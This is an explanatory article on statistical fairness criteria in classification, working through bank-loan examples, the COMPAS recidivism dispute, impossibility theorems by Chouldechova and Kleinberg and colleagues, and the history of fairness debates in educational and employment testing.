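# Why statistical fairness criteria conflict, what people judge to be fair, and how models copy human bias

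## How fairness in classification is measured

Classification means assigning people or things to categories when nobody yet knows the right one. Banks predict whether loan applicants will repay, courts predict whether defendants will offend again, and employers predict whether candidates would do the job well. Statistical models now do part of this work, and machine learning researchers study whether the models treat people of different races, sexes or ages fairly. The researchers have proposed dozens of numerical tests of fairness, most of them variants of a few ideas that conflict with one another.

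According to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023) by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, specialists in educational testing wrote down similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, before the field existed. Anne Cleary, who studied college entrance tests, considered a test unbiased if, once a student's test score was known, knowing the student's group did not help predict their grades.

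### Scores, cut-offs and errors

In an invented example, a bank has 200 loan applicants, 100 from Group A and 100 from Group B. A model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the risk of default. To keep the arithmetic simple, the only scores it gives are 0.2 and 0.8. The bank turns the score into a yes-or-no decision by flagging everyone above a cut-off of 0.5 as a likely defaulter.

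To check the model, the bank needs to know which applicants would default, so suppose it lends to everyone for one trial year, then records who defaults. This recorded outcome, which the model is meant to predict, is the label. "Positive" is used as in medicine, to mean that the thing being tested for is present, so a positive label here means that the applicant defaulted. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is positive.

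| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and defaulted (correct) | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but repaid (false positive) | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged, but defaulted (false negative) | 10 | 16 |
| Not flagged, and repaid (correct) | 40 | 64 |
| Base rate | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% |
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 10/50 = 20% | 4/68 = 6% |
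| False negative rate (FNR) | 10/50 = 20% | 16/32 = 50% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |

The rates differ mainly in their denominators. The FPR is a share of the people who repaid, the FNR a share of the people who defaulted, and the PPV a share of the people the model flagged. The four people the model wrongly flagged in Group B are 6% of that group's repayers but 20% of its flagged applicants. Both figures are correct, but it is easy to quote one where the other is relevant.

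Moving the cut-off reduces one type of error but increases the other. A cut-off of 0.5 is suitable when both errors cost the same, but in lending they don't. *Classification* describes a bank that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. Such a bank would lose money on average by lending to people whose risk of default is above one in seven, so it would refuse everyone in the example.

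Papers also differ in which outcome they call positive. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the term for the favourable outcome, such as repaying the loan. The ten reliable applicants in Group A whom the model flagged, counted as false positives in the table above, would therefore be false negatives in that paper.

### Criteria that compare groups

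A model satisfies demographic parity if it flags the same share of every group. Writing D = 1 for a flag and G for the group, the condition is P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). The bank's model fails it because it flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other. The rationale for the criterion is that all groups have an equal claim to loans, jobs or places, so each should get its proportional share. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

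Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. The first is that a firm can satisfy it by hiring 10% of each group, even if it chooses carefully in one group and more or less at random in the other. This can happen unintentionally if the firm has little data on one of the groups. *Classification* adds that the carelessly chosen hires will then perform worse, which gives their group a bad track record. The second objection is that demographic parity rules out even a perfect model when base rates differ. A model that correctly predicted every default would flag 50 people in Group A and 32 in Group B, which violates demographic parity.

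Some papers call demographic parity "disparate impact", a term from US discrimination law. In law, disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. It differs from disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) summarizes the difference by linking disparate treatment to the process and disparate impact to the outcome. Using the legal term for demographic parity is slightly misleading, because unequal shares are only part of the legal definition, which also considers whether the practice is justified.

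The closest thing to a numerical standard is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that one group's success rate should be at least 80% of another's. The bank would approve 50 people in Group A for every 80 in Group B, a ratio of 62.5%, which is below that threshold. Deleting the protected trait from the data does not guarantee fairness either. Kilbertus (2021) points out in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* that a model can recover an applicant's gender from their name, and with enough features it can recover almost any trait.

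The equal error rates criterion, which Hardt and colleagues named equalized odds, requires the FPR and the FNR to be the same in every group. Formally, P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), where Y is the label and y is either 0 or 1. The criterion compares people who had the same outcome. At the bank, an applicant who would have repaid has a 20% chance of refusal in Group A and a 6% chance in Group B, and has done nothing to deserve the difference. Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds always allows a perfect model, because such a model makes no errors in any group. Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker version, equal opportunity, which covers only people with the favourable outcome. For the bank, this means an equal FPR, so applicants who would repay should have the same chance of a loan in every group, but the FNR may differ.

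*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) states the same idea for scores, before anyone applies a cut-off. Balance for the negative class holds if people with a negative label have the same average score in each group, and balance for the positive class holds if people with a positive label do. Among the bank's repayers, the average score is 0.32 in Group A and about 0.24 in Group B, so balance for the negative class fails too.

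Predictive parity compares the people the model flagged. It holds if the PPV is the same in every group, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B). The bank's model satisfies it because four in five flagged applicants in each group default. The criterion appeals to people who have to act on the flag, because if a flag meant an 80% risk in one group and a 50% risk in the other, a loan officer would have reason to take it less seriously for the second group.

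Calibration within groups extends this to every score. Among people with score s in any group, a share s must have a positive label: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s. The bank's model meets this criterion. Of the people with a score of 0.8, 40 of 50 in Group A and 16 of 20 in Group B defaulted. Of those with a score of 0.2, 10 of 50 in Group A and 16 of 80 in Group B did. Kleinberg and colleagues write that calibrated scores "mean what they claim to mean". But a score of 0.8 describes the people who share it as a group, and *Classification* warns against reading it as the chance that one particular person will default.

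Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given cut-off, although the two criteria look nearly identical. Suppose a different model gives flagged people scores of 0.6 or 0.9, and flags 40 people in each of two groups. In the first group, 10 people score 0.6 and 30 score 0.9, so 6 + 27 = 33 default. In the second, 30 score 0.6 and 10 score 0.9, so 18 + 9 = 27 default. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but the PPV is 82.5% in the first and 67.5% in the second.

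Calibration also takes little extra work. A model trained only for accuracy tends to be roughly calibrated for each group, provided that it can tell the groups apart from the data. *Classification* reports a test in which a standard model was trained to predict income from census records in California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes, although nobody had adjusted it for fairness. A developer who promises calibration may therefore be promising little beyond ordinary good practice.

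Research papers often group these criteria under three names from probability theory. Independence means the score or decision is statistically unrelated to the group. For decisions, this is demographic parity. Separation means the score or decision is unrelated to the group among people with the same label, which gives equal error rates. Sufficiency means the label is unrelated to the group among people with the same score or decision, and it covers predictive parity and calibration. Strictly, sufficiency is slightly weaker than calibration, because it allows a score of 0.8 to correspond to a default rate of 60%, as long as it does so in every group.

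### Treating similar individuals alike

All of these criteria are about averages, which may not matter to a person who has lost out. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines an employer whose model recommends more men than women for interview. The employer adjusts the model to even out the numbers. A man dropped from the list then complains that women with very similar qualifications are still on it.

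His complaint appeals to individual fairness, the demand that similar people get similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues formalized this in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). Someone first specifies a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, ranging from 0 to 1, where 0 means they are alike in every way that matters to the task. The classifier M then gives each person a probability of each outcome, and the difference between two people's probabilities may not exceed the distance between them: D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y). If two applicants are 0.1 apart and the first has a 30% chance of refusal, the second's must be between 20% and 40%.

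The condition uses probabilities because a sharp cut-off can violate it badly. With a cut-off at 0.5, applicants with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite decisions with certainty, although they are only 0.02 apart if distance is measured as the difference in scores.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining the distance, the measure of how similar two people are, is among the most challenging aspects of their framework. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it, and that it should be open to public debate. Treating similar people similarly guarantees approximate demographic parity, or nearly equal shares for two groups, only if the groups as a whole are close together by this measure. If they are far apart, the condition alone permits large differences in their shares.

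Binns argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. Whether the man and the women in his example are "similar" depends on which differences should count, and the same moral question leads people to compare groups. Dwork and colleagues give an example that supports him. Some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students, and a distance based on the adjusted scores could count two applicants with different raw scores as alike. Binns also observes that an individually fair model still treats everyone with the same recorded features alike, so it is less individual than it sounds. His argument seems right, but the employer must still decide whose qualifications to adjust and by how much.

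### What the label records

Checking demographic parity requires only each person's decision and group membership. Equal error rates, predictive parity and calibration also require the label Y, which is assumed to be correct for each person, so their results are unreliable when the labels are wrong.

Some labels are measured outcomes, such as a missed loan payment, which happens or doesn't regardless of what the loan officer thought of the applicant. Repayment records still have gaps because banks don't lend to everybody, and Kilbertus points out that a lender sees repayment only for the loans it granted.

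Other measured outcomes are proxies for something nobody can observe. Criminal justice models usually predict new arrests, although the real concern is new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If offenders in one group are more likely to be caught than offenders in another, comparing the groups' error rates can mislead in either direction.

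*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, an earlier chapter of the same textbook, gives another example, from health care. A system meant to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care used their predicted costs as the measure of need. Black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other races, partly because they received less care, so the system underestimated their need. The chapter adds that if the health system's real aim was to save money, then cost was the right thing to predict and the problem was the aim itself.

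Some labels record human decisions instead of outcomes, and a model trained on them is an imitating model. If the bank trains its model on which applicants its officers rejected, the model learns to predict what an officer would do, and the data do not show who would have repaid. The fairness tests can still be run, but they measure agreement with the officers. Suppose that 20 people in each group would have defaulted, and that prejudiced officers rejected 50 from Group A and 20 from Group B. A model that copied the officers perfectly would have an FPR and an FNR of zero and a PPV of 100% in both groups, and scores of 0 and 1 would be perfectly calibrated. It would therefore pass every test that uses the label. Only demographic parity would show a difference between the groups, but it would not show whether the cause was prejudice or a real difference in risk.

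Less extreme versions of this occur in experiments. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a model stayed calibrated against a biased label while its calibration against the true label got steadily worse as the bias grew. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that biased labels for a disadvantaged group consistently harmed the model's performance for that group. Even with fairly weak bias, the group could be better off if developers left it out of the training data, although people often propose more data as the remedy.

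A model that imitates human decisions can also go wrong when those decisions were not prejudiced. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of software that learns to grade essays from teachers' marks. Good essays tend to use sophisticated vocabulary, so the software may match the teachers quite closely by rewarding it, without checking whether the arguments are coherent or the facts are correct.

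## The COMPAS dispute and the proof that the criteria conflict

The conflict between these criteria became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a US news organisation, concluded in its 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant much the same for Black and white defendants. Each side's figures supported its claim because the two sides used different criteria. Within a year, researchers had proved that no imperfect score could satisfy both criteria if the two groups had different rearrest rates.

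### What ProPublica and Northpointe measured

US courts use risk scores at many stages, from setting bond to deciding whom to release. *Machine Bias* contrasts two defendants scored by COMPAS. COMPAS rated Borden, who is Black, high risk, but Borden had no new charges afterwards, so the rating was a false positive. It rated Prater, who is white, low risk, but Prater later broke into a warehouse and received an eight-year prison term, which made that rating a false negative.

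The method COMPAS uses to calculate scores is only partly public. *Machine Bias* reports that the scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records, and that Northpointe keeps the calculation secret. Northpointe, now called equivant, objected when other researchers wrote that the risk score had 137 inputs. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of the questions concern a defendant's needs and are not used to predict risk.

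*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters collected their data. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom COMPAS had assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessments made before trial, because the county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release, and then searched public records for new arrests. They gave a positive label to defendants who were arrested again within two years, not counting traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court hearing.

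COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters counted a medium or high score as a flag because Northpointe's guide says that supervision agencies are more interested in these scores than in low ones. The results below are for the Black and white defendants with two years of records. The counts are ProPublica's, and the percentages are calculated from them.

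| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest (correct) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest (false positive) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest (false negative) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest (correct) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% |
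| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica drew attention to two differences in error rates, both of which favoured white defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among those who were, it had failed to flag 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones.

According to Chouldechova, Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Of the defendants it flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so a judge had no reason to discount a flag for either group. Three other researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, found that COMPAS also passed a test of calibration.

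Some critics thought the cut-off was too low and proposed flagging only the top scores. When ProPublica tried this, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones, but the ratio between them grew. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs. She also thought a high cut-off fitted badly with research in which missing a reoffender counted as 2.6 to 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

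Criminal records explain part of the gap. In Chouldechova's analysis of defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. ProPublica ran a similar regression on all defendants and found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. That figure is weaker evidence than the counts because the regression grouped age, its strongest predictor, into only three bands, so an age difference between the races within a band could look like an effect of race.

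The data also have flaws. The reporters matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and about 4% of the matches were wrong in a random sample of 400 cases. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) criticizes how the reporters built the two-year datasets, which many later papers on fairness have reused. Northpointe objected to the choice of samples. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends that choice by saying that one of the statistical models needed two full years of records for each person and the other did not. The percentages in the table may therefore be somewhat off, but the argument that follows depends only on a difference in base rates.

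COMPAS failed one test of the kind Northpointe favoured when the comparison was by sex rather than race. Of the women it rated high risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men, so a high score overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but ProPublica found that Broward County did not use it.

### Why the error rates had to differ

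Chouldechova showed that the error rates, the PPV and the base rate are tied together by a single equation, which takes a few lines to derive. In a group of N people with base rate p, there are pN people with a positive label. The model flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so it correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) people. For each of those there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. If the PPV is 80%, for example, four flags in five are correct, which makes a quarter of a false positive for every correct flag. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people with a negative label gives the FPR:

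FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the odds of a positive label. In Broward County, about 106 Black defendants were arrested again for every 100 who were not. For white defendants, the ratio was about 65 to 100. With the other two factors from the table, the equation gives 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448 for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235 for white defendants. Both match the FPRs in the table because the equation is true of any set of counts.

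If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for both groups, the last two factors would be the same for Black and white defendants, and the ratio of their FPRs would equal the ratio of their odds, 1.059 to 0.649, or 1.63 to 1. Across defendants of all races, COMPAS had a PPV of 61.4% and an FNR of 37.4%. If it had those values in both groups, the FPR would be 41.8% for Black defendants and 25.6% for white defendants. Other shared values would change both FPRs, but their ratio would stay at 1.63 as long as there were any false positives.

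The actual ratio was 1.91. COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested but only 52% of the white ones, which raised the FPR for Black defendants further. Their slightly higher PPV offset only part of this increase. The equation therefore does not explain everything ProPublica found. Equal PPVs would have made some difference in error rates unavoidable, but the FPR gap did not have to be this large, and the differences in the two error rates did not both have to disadvantage Black defendants.

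A developer can choose which of the three quantities to leave unequal. Chouldechova goes through the options:

- **Unequal FNRs.** To bring the Black FPR down to the white one while matching the white PPV, COMPAS would need an FNR of about 68% for Black defendants. It would miss about 1,290 of the 1,901 who had a new arrest, instead of 532.
- **Unequal FPRs.** This is the case just worked out, with 41.8% against 25.6%.
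- **Unequal PPVs.** If both groups had the error rates COMPAS had overall, an FPR of 32.3% and an FNR of 37.4%, the PPV would be about 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white ones.

Chouldechova suspects that unequal positive predictive values may be the best choice in some cases. A court could produce them by using a different cut-off for each group, but this raises other difficulties.

She also calculates how the error rates would affect sentences. If a flag adds a fixed amount to a person's sentence, the average difference between the groups among people who would not reoffend is that amount multiplied by the difference in FPR. With the Broward rates and an extra 12 months for a flag, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts. This would happen even if judges responded to every flag in the same way. But the calculation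 assumes that a flag is bad for the defendant, and some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help.

### The proof for scores

The equation applies once somebody has chosen a cut-off. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result about the scores themselves. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

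The proof starts from the fact that calibration fixes each group's average score. If n people in a group have the score s, they add ns to the group's total score, and calibration means that ns of them have a positive label. This is true for every score, so the group's total score equals its number of positive labels, and its average score equals its base rate p.

That average also combines the scores of two kinds of people. Call the average score of people with a positive label y, and that of people with a negative label x. The first make up a share p of the group and the second a share 1 − p, so

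p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, or, rearranged, x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

For each group, this equation describes a straight line through the point x = 0, y = 1, with a slope that depends on the base rate. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y, so that pair of values must lie on both lines. If the base rates differ, the slopes differ, and the lines meet only at x = 0, y = 1. Since scores can't go below 0 or above 1, these averages mean that everyone with a negative label scored exactly 0 and everyone with a positive label scored exactly 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same line, and any point on it satisfies the conditions.

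Suppose Broward County had a calibrated score that averaged 0.60 among rearrested defendants in each racial group. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the score would then have to average 0.42 for Black defendants and 0.26 for white defendants.

The proof does not need full calibration. In *Beyond Incompatibility*, Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022) replace calibration with the weaker requirement that each group's average score equal its base rate. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, weaken this further by allowing the average score to be too high or too low by the same amount in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result also holds for people's estimates, so replacing COMPAS with judges' own estimates of risk would not remove the conflict.

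Neither exception helps much in criminal justice. COMPAS was far from perfect. By ProPublica's calculation, it ranked two randomly chosen defendants in the right order only 63.6% of the time. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. Giving everyone the same score would then meet all three, but it would be useless to a court.

Relaxing the conditions a little doesn't help much either. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Smola and Smola give a more precise version. For a calibrated score and groups A and B, it reduces to

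(p_A − p_B) × [(1 − y_A) + x_A] = p_B(y_A − y_B) + (1 − p_B)(x_A − x_B).

The left side multiplies the difference in base rates by how far group A's average scores fall short of perfect ones. The right side is a weighted sum of the two imbalances. In the Broward example, both sides come to about 0.10. If the base rates differed by one percentage point instead of twelve, both sides would be below 0.01, and few people would notice. How much the conflict matters therefore depends on the difference in base rates and on how close the scores are to perfect. People tend to forget this when they cite the theorem as a blanket impossibility.

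Calibrated scores can give two groups equal error rates without contradicting the theorem. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) gives an example. One group contains 40 positives and 10 negatives, and the other contains 10 positives and 40 negatives. A model flags all the positives and a fifth of the negatives in each group, so the FPR is 20% and the FNR is zero in both. Of the people flagged, 40 out of 42 are positive in the first group and 10 out of 18 in the second. If the model gives flagged people those fractions as their scores, 0.95 and 0.56, and gives everyone else 0, the scores are calibrated.

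Balance still fails, because people with a positive label have an average score of 0.95 in one group and 0.56 in the other. Error rates are equal at a cut-off of 0.5, but at 0.6 the model flags nobody in the second group, so that group's FNR rises to 100%. A calibrated score can have equal error rates at one cut-off if the PPVs are allowed to differ, but it can't have them at every cut-off unless it is perfect.

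### What each pair of criteria allows

The COMPAS dispute set calibration against equal error rates. Demographic parity, which neither side relied on, conflicts with both. Smola and Smola sharpen earlier results by Barocas and colleagues into a theorem that any two of these three criteria conflict if base rates differ between groups and the criteria must hold for the whole score, not just at one cut-off.

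| Pair of criteria | What can satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equal error rates | Only a score that carries no information about the label |
| Equal error rates and calibration | Only a perfect score |
| Demographic parity and calibration | Nothing |

The conflict between demographic parity and equal error rates is easiest to prove for decisions. If p is the share of a group with positive labels, the model flags a share p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR of that group. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the shares flagged differ by (p_A − p_B)(1 − FNR − FPR). When p_A and p_B differ, this is zero only if 1 − FNR equals FPR, in which case the model flags people with positive and negative labels equally often and its decisions carry no information about the label.

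A weak predictor with equal error rates across groups flags them at similar rates. If COMPAS had its overall error rates in both groups, it would have flagged about 48% of Black defendants and 44% of white defendants, compared with the actual 59% and 35%. A perfect predictor would flag 51% and 39%. Better prediction therefore reduces the conflict between calibration and equal error rates but increases the conflict between equal error rates and demographic parity.

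If two groups have different base rates, no score can satisfy both calibration and demographic parity. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so the averages differ, but demographic parity requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups.

Predictive parity, unlike calibration, is compatible with demographic parity. Suppose a model flags 40% of each group in Broward County with a PPV of 65%. It meets both criteria, but about 42% of the Black defendants it does not flag and 22% of the white ones would have a new arrest.

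Chouldechova's equation allows an exception that people often miss, and Chouldechova herself states the result without it. If a model makes no false positives, its PPV is 100% and the factor (1 − PPV)/PPV is zero. The FPR is then zero in every group regardless of base rates, and the FNRs can also be equal. Suppose the bank from the earlier example flags 25 of the 50 defaulters in Group A, 16 of the 32 in Group B and none of the repayers. In both groups, the PPV is 100%, the FPR is zero and the FNR is 50%. Predictive parity and equal error rates both hold, even though the base rates differ and the model misses half of the defaulters.

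Smola and Smola include this exception in their statement of the result, along with the useless case of a model that never flags anyone correctly. The exception doesn't contradict the theorem about scores. Among the people the bank did not flag, 25 of 75 in Group A and 16 of 84 in Group B would default. A calibrated score would have to give them 0.33 and 0.19, which upsets the balance between the groups. The exception is useful where some evidence is conclusive, so that every flag is certain to be right. Predictions of reoffending have no such evidence, and even the highest COMPAS category contained false positives in both groups.

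*The Pokémon Theorem* proves that if two groups differ at all in the data a model uses, then for any finite list of fairness criteria the model satisfies, there is another it violates, even when the base rates are equal. The violation may not matter, since the criterion may compare the groups on something nobody cares about. But passing a list of tests can't by itself certify a model as fair, because somebody still has to argue that those tests are the ones that matter.

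### The same conflict in educational testing

Little of this was new in 2016. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes how the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 led people to ask whether entrance and employment tests discriminated, and how researchers on testing spent about a decade trying to define fairness mathematically. In that research, a positive label meant success at college or in a job.

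Cleary's definition, under which a given score should predict the same grades in every group, resembles calibration. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that it did not account for what happened when a college applied a cut-off. He proposed that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same for each group. COMPAS did badly by this standard, flagging 114 Black defendants for every 100 who were rearrested and 88 white defendants for every 100 who were rearrested. Thorndike wrote that his approach and the one based on individual predictions "will always be in conflict".

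In the same year Richard Darlington put the definitions into a common form, using three correlations: between group and test score, between group and later success, and between test score and later success. Each definition allows a particular correlation between group and test score:

- Cleary's definition allows the correlation between group and success divided by the correlation between score and success.
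- Thorndike's allows the correlation between group and success itself.
- A third, under which the group has no effect on the score among people who are equally successful, allows the product of the two. It corresponds to equal error rates.
- A fourth, corresponding to demographic parity, allows no correlation at all.

If the correlation between group and success is 0.2 and the correlation between score and success is 0.5, the four definitions allow correlations between group and score of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. They disagree most when the test predicts poorly, because Cleary's definition then permits a larger difference in scores between the groups and the one based on equal success permits a smaller one. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions are compatible only if the test predicts perfectly or success is unrelated to group. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two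 exceptions 45 years later, in a more general proof. Their 2016 theorem covers any scores, whereas Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that Darlington's formula for Cleary's definition holds only for data with a multivariate normal distribution, the bell curve in several dimensions.

Other modern criteria date from these years. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group, which is now called equal opportunity. Robert Linn described predictive parity that year without recommending it. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equal error rates and a stricter form of predictive parity that also covers the people a test rejects. They concluded that rules based on parity between groups could support the discrimination they were meant to correct. They preferred to choose the selection policy that would do the most good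 overall, counting reduced disadvantage as one of the benefits.

Work on such definitions largely stopped after 1976. In 2001, Cole called the results disappointing because nobody had found a statistic that could settle whether a test was fair. Several of the researchers had already concluded that choosing between definitions was a matter of values. The later mathematics has not changed that, because it shows which combinations of criteria are impossible but gives no reason to prefer one criterion to another.

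### Rearrest is not reoffending

Thorndike also criticized the early work for assuming that its measure of success was "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased". The same objection applies to COMPAS. According to Northpointe's guide, the score predicts a new offence within two years, but both ProPublica and Northpointe tested it against arrests. Police fail to solve most crimes, and they may be more likely to arrest reoffenders of one race than of another.

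Kleinberg and colleagues make no assumption about how the labels came about, so their theorem holds whether the labels record arrests, convictions or actual offences. But it applies to each label separately, using that label's base rates. If Black and white defendants reoffended at the same rate but were arrested at different rates, the theorem would not rule out a score that met all three conditions for reoffending, even though no score could meet them for arrests unless it predicted arrests perfectly.

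The Broward figures are compatible with that possibility. If 60% of both groups reoffended, and the police arrested 86% of the Black reoffenders and 66% of the white ones, this would produce the recorded base rates of 51% and 39%. If we also assume that, within each race, the police were equally likely to catch reoffenders with high and low scores, and that they arrested nobody who was innocent, we can recalculate the table for actual offences. The PPV becomes about 73% for Black defendants and 90% for white ones, so Northpointe's defence fails. The FPRs become 39% and 9%, a worse disparity than the one ProPublica reported.

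Under other assumptions, the conflict between the criteria would remain. If the police caught 80% of reoffenders in both groups, the true base rates would be about 64% and 49%, a wider gap than the one in arrests. Arrest records alone can't show which assumptions are right, because they don't distinguish people who reoffended without getting caught from people who did not reoffend.

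## Proposals for getting round the conflict, and what each gives up

A bank or court can avoid the conflict by dropping one of the theorems' assumptions. It could treat the groups differently, accept rates that are only nearly equal, or change what happens when someone is flagged. Each of these can work, but requires giving something up.

### Different cut-offs for each group

A bank can equalize error rates without retraining its model by using a different cut-off for each group. Hardt and colleagues show that this is enough for equal opportunity, which involves only one of the two error rates. The bank moves one group's cut-off until that rate is the same for both groups. Matching both rates usually also requires making some decisions at random, because one group's outcomes are often easier to predict than the other's. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*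 points out that the bank can then equalize the rates only by making predictions worse for the group the model predicts better.

The bank from the earlier example gave every applicant a score of 0.2 or 0.8. With a single cut-off of 0.5, the FPR was 20% in Group A and 6% in Group B, and the FNR was 20% and 50%. If the bank insists on equal error rates, it makes the fewest mistakes by flagging people with these probabilities:

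| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flag with a score of 0.8 | 68% | 100% |
| Chance of a flag with a score of 0.2 | 0% | 8% |
| FPR | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| FNR | 46% | 46% |
| PPV | 80% | 65% |
| Default rate among people not flagged | 35% | 20% |

The bank now makes about 54 mistakes per 200 applicants instead of 40. Two applicants with the same score may get different decisions because they belong to different groups or, within the same group, by chance. The PPV was 80% in both groups but is now unequal.

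In this example both groups get worse predictions. Smola and Smola computed the most informative decisions with equal error rates for three real datasets, one of them COMPAS. The harder-to-predict group did no worse than it would have with its own best cut-off, so the whole loss fell on the other group.

Developers can also reweight the training data, as Amsterdam did for a welfare model, but separate cut-offs can be applied to a finished model. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a standard program for setting them on data from lending, health care, criminal justice and other fields. The program reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the groups' selection rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where they had differed by less than 5 points. The five failures among the large disparities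 disappeared when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cut-offs on data the model had not seen in training, so they probably reflect noise more than a flaw in the method. Identical runs of the program also produced different results until the random number generator had a fixed starting point, so an applicant's result could depend on which run the bank used.

### The ban on race-adjusted test scores

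US agencies used group-specific scoring for job applicants in the 1980s. State employment offices gave job seekers the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test of cognitive, motor and numerical skills, and used the results to decide whom to refer to employers. The Labor Department encouraged the offices to grade Black and Latino applicants only against other members of their own group, a practice known as race-norming. In one family of occupations, according to a 1989 report by the National Academies, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with a raw score of 327 both had an adjusted score of 70, which gave them the same standing for referral. According to *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test* in the Los Angeles Times, about 30 state agencies used the test to assess some 600,000 applicants a year.

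If an office refers everyone above a given adjusted score, it refers about the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. But the 1989 report defended the adjustment on the basis of the test's errors. The test predicted job performance only modestly, so a cut-off on raw scores turned away many people who would have done the job well, and these mistakes fell more heavily on minority applicants. ProPublica made a similar complaint about COMPAS.

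Many people thought race-norming was worse than the problem it was meant to solve. In June 1991, *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy* in the Los Angeles Times reported that the Anti-Defamation League said the practice promoted discrimination. Evan Kemp, who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, called it "condescending and inequitable". But Richard Seymour of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argued that the raw scores were misleading, partly because more white applicants had gone to schools that gave standardized tests and so knew the format. The government had no settled view either. The National Academies report says federal agencies broadly agreed on race-conscious employment policy until 1981, when the Justice Department took a sharply different view of the law under a new administration.

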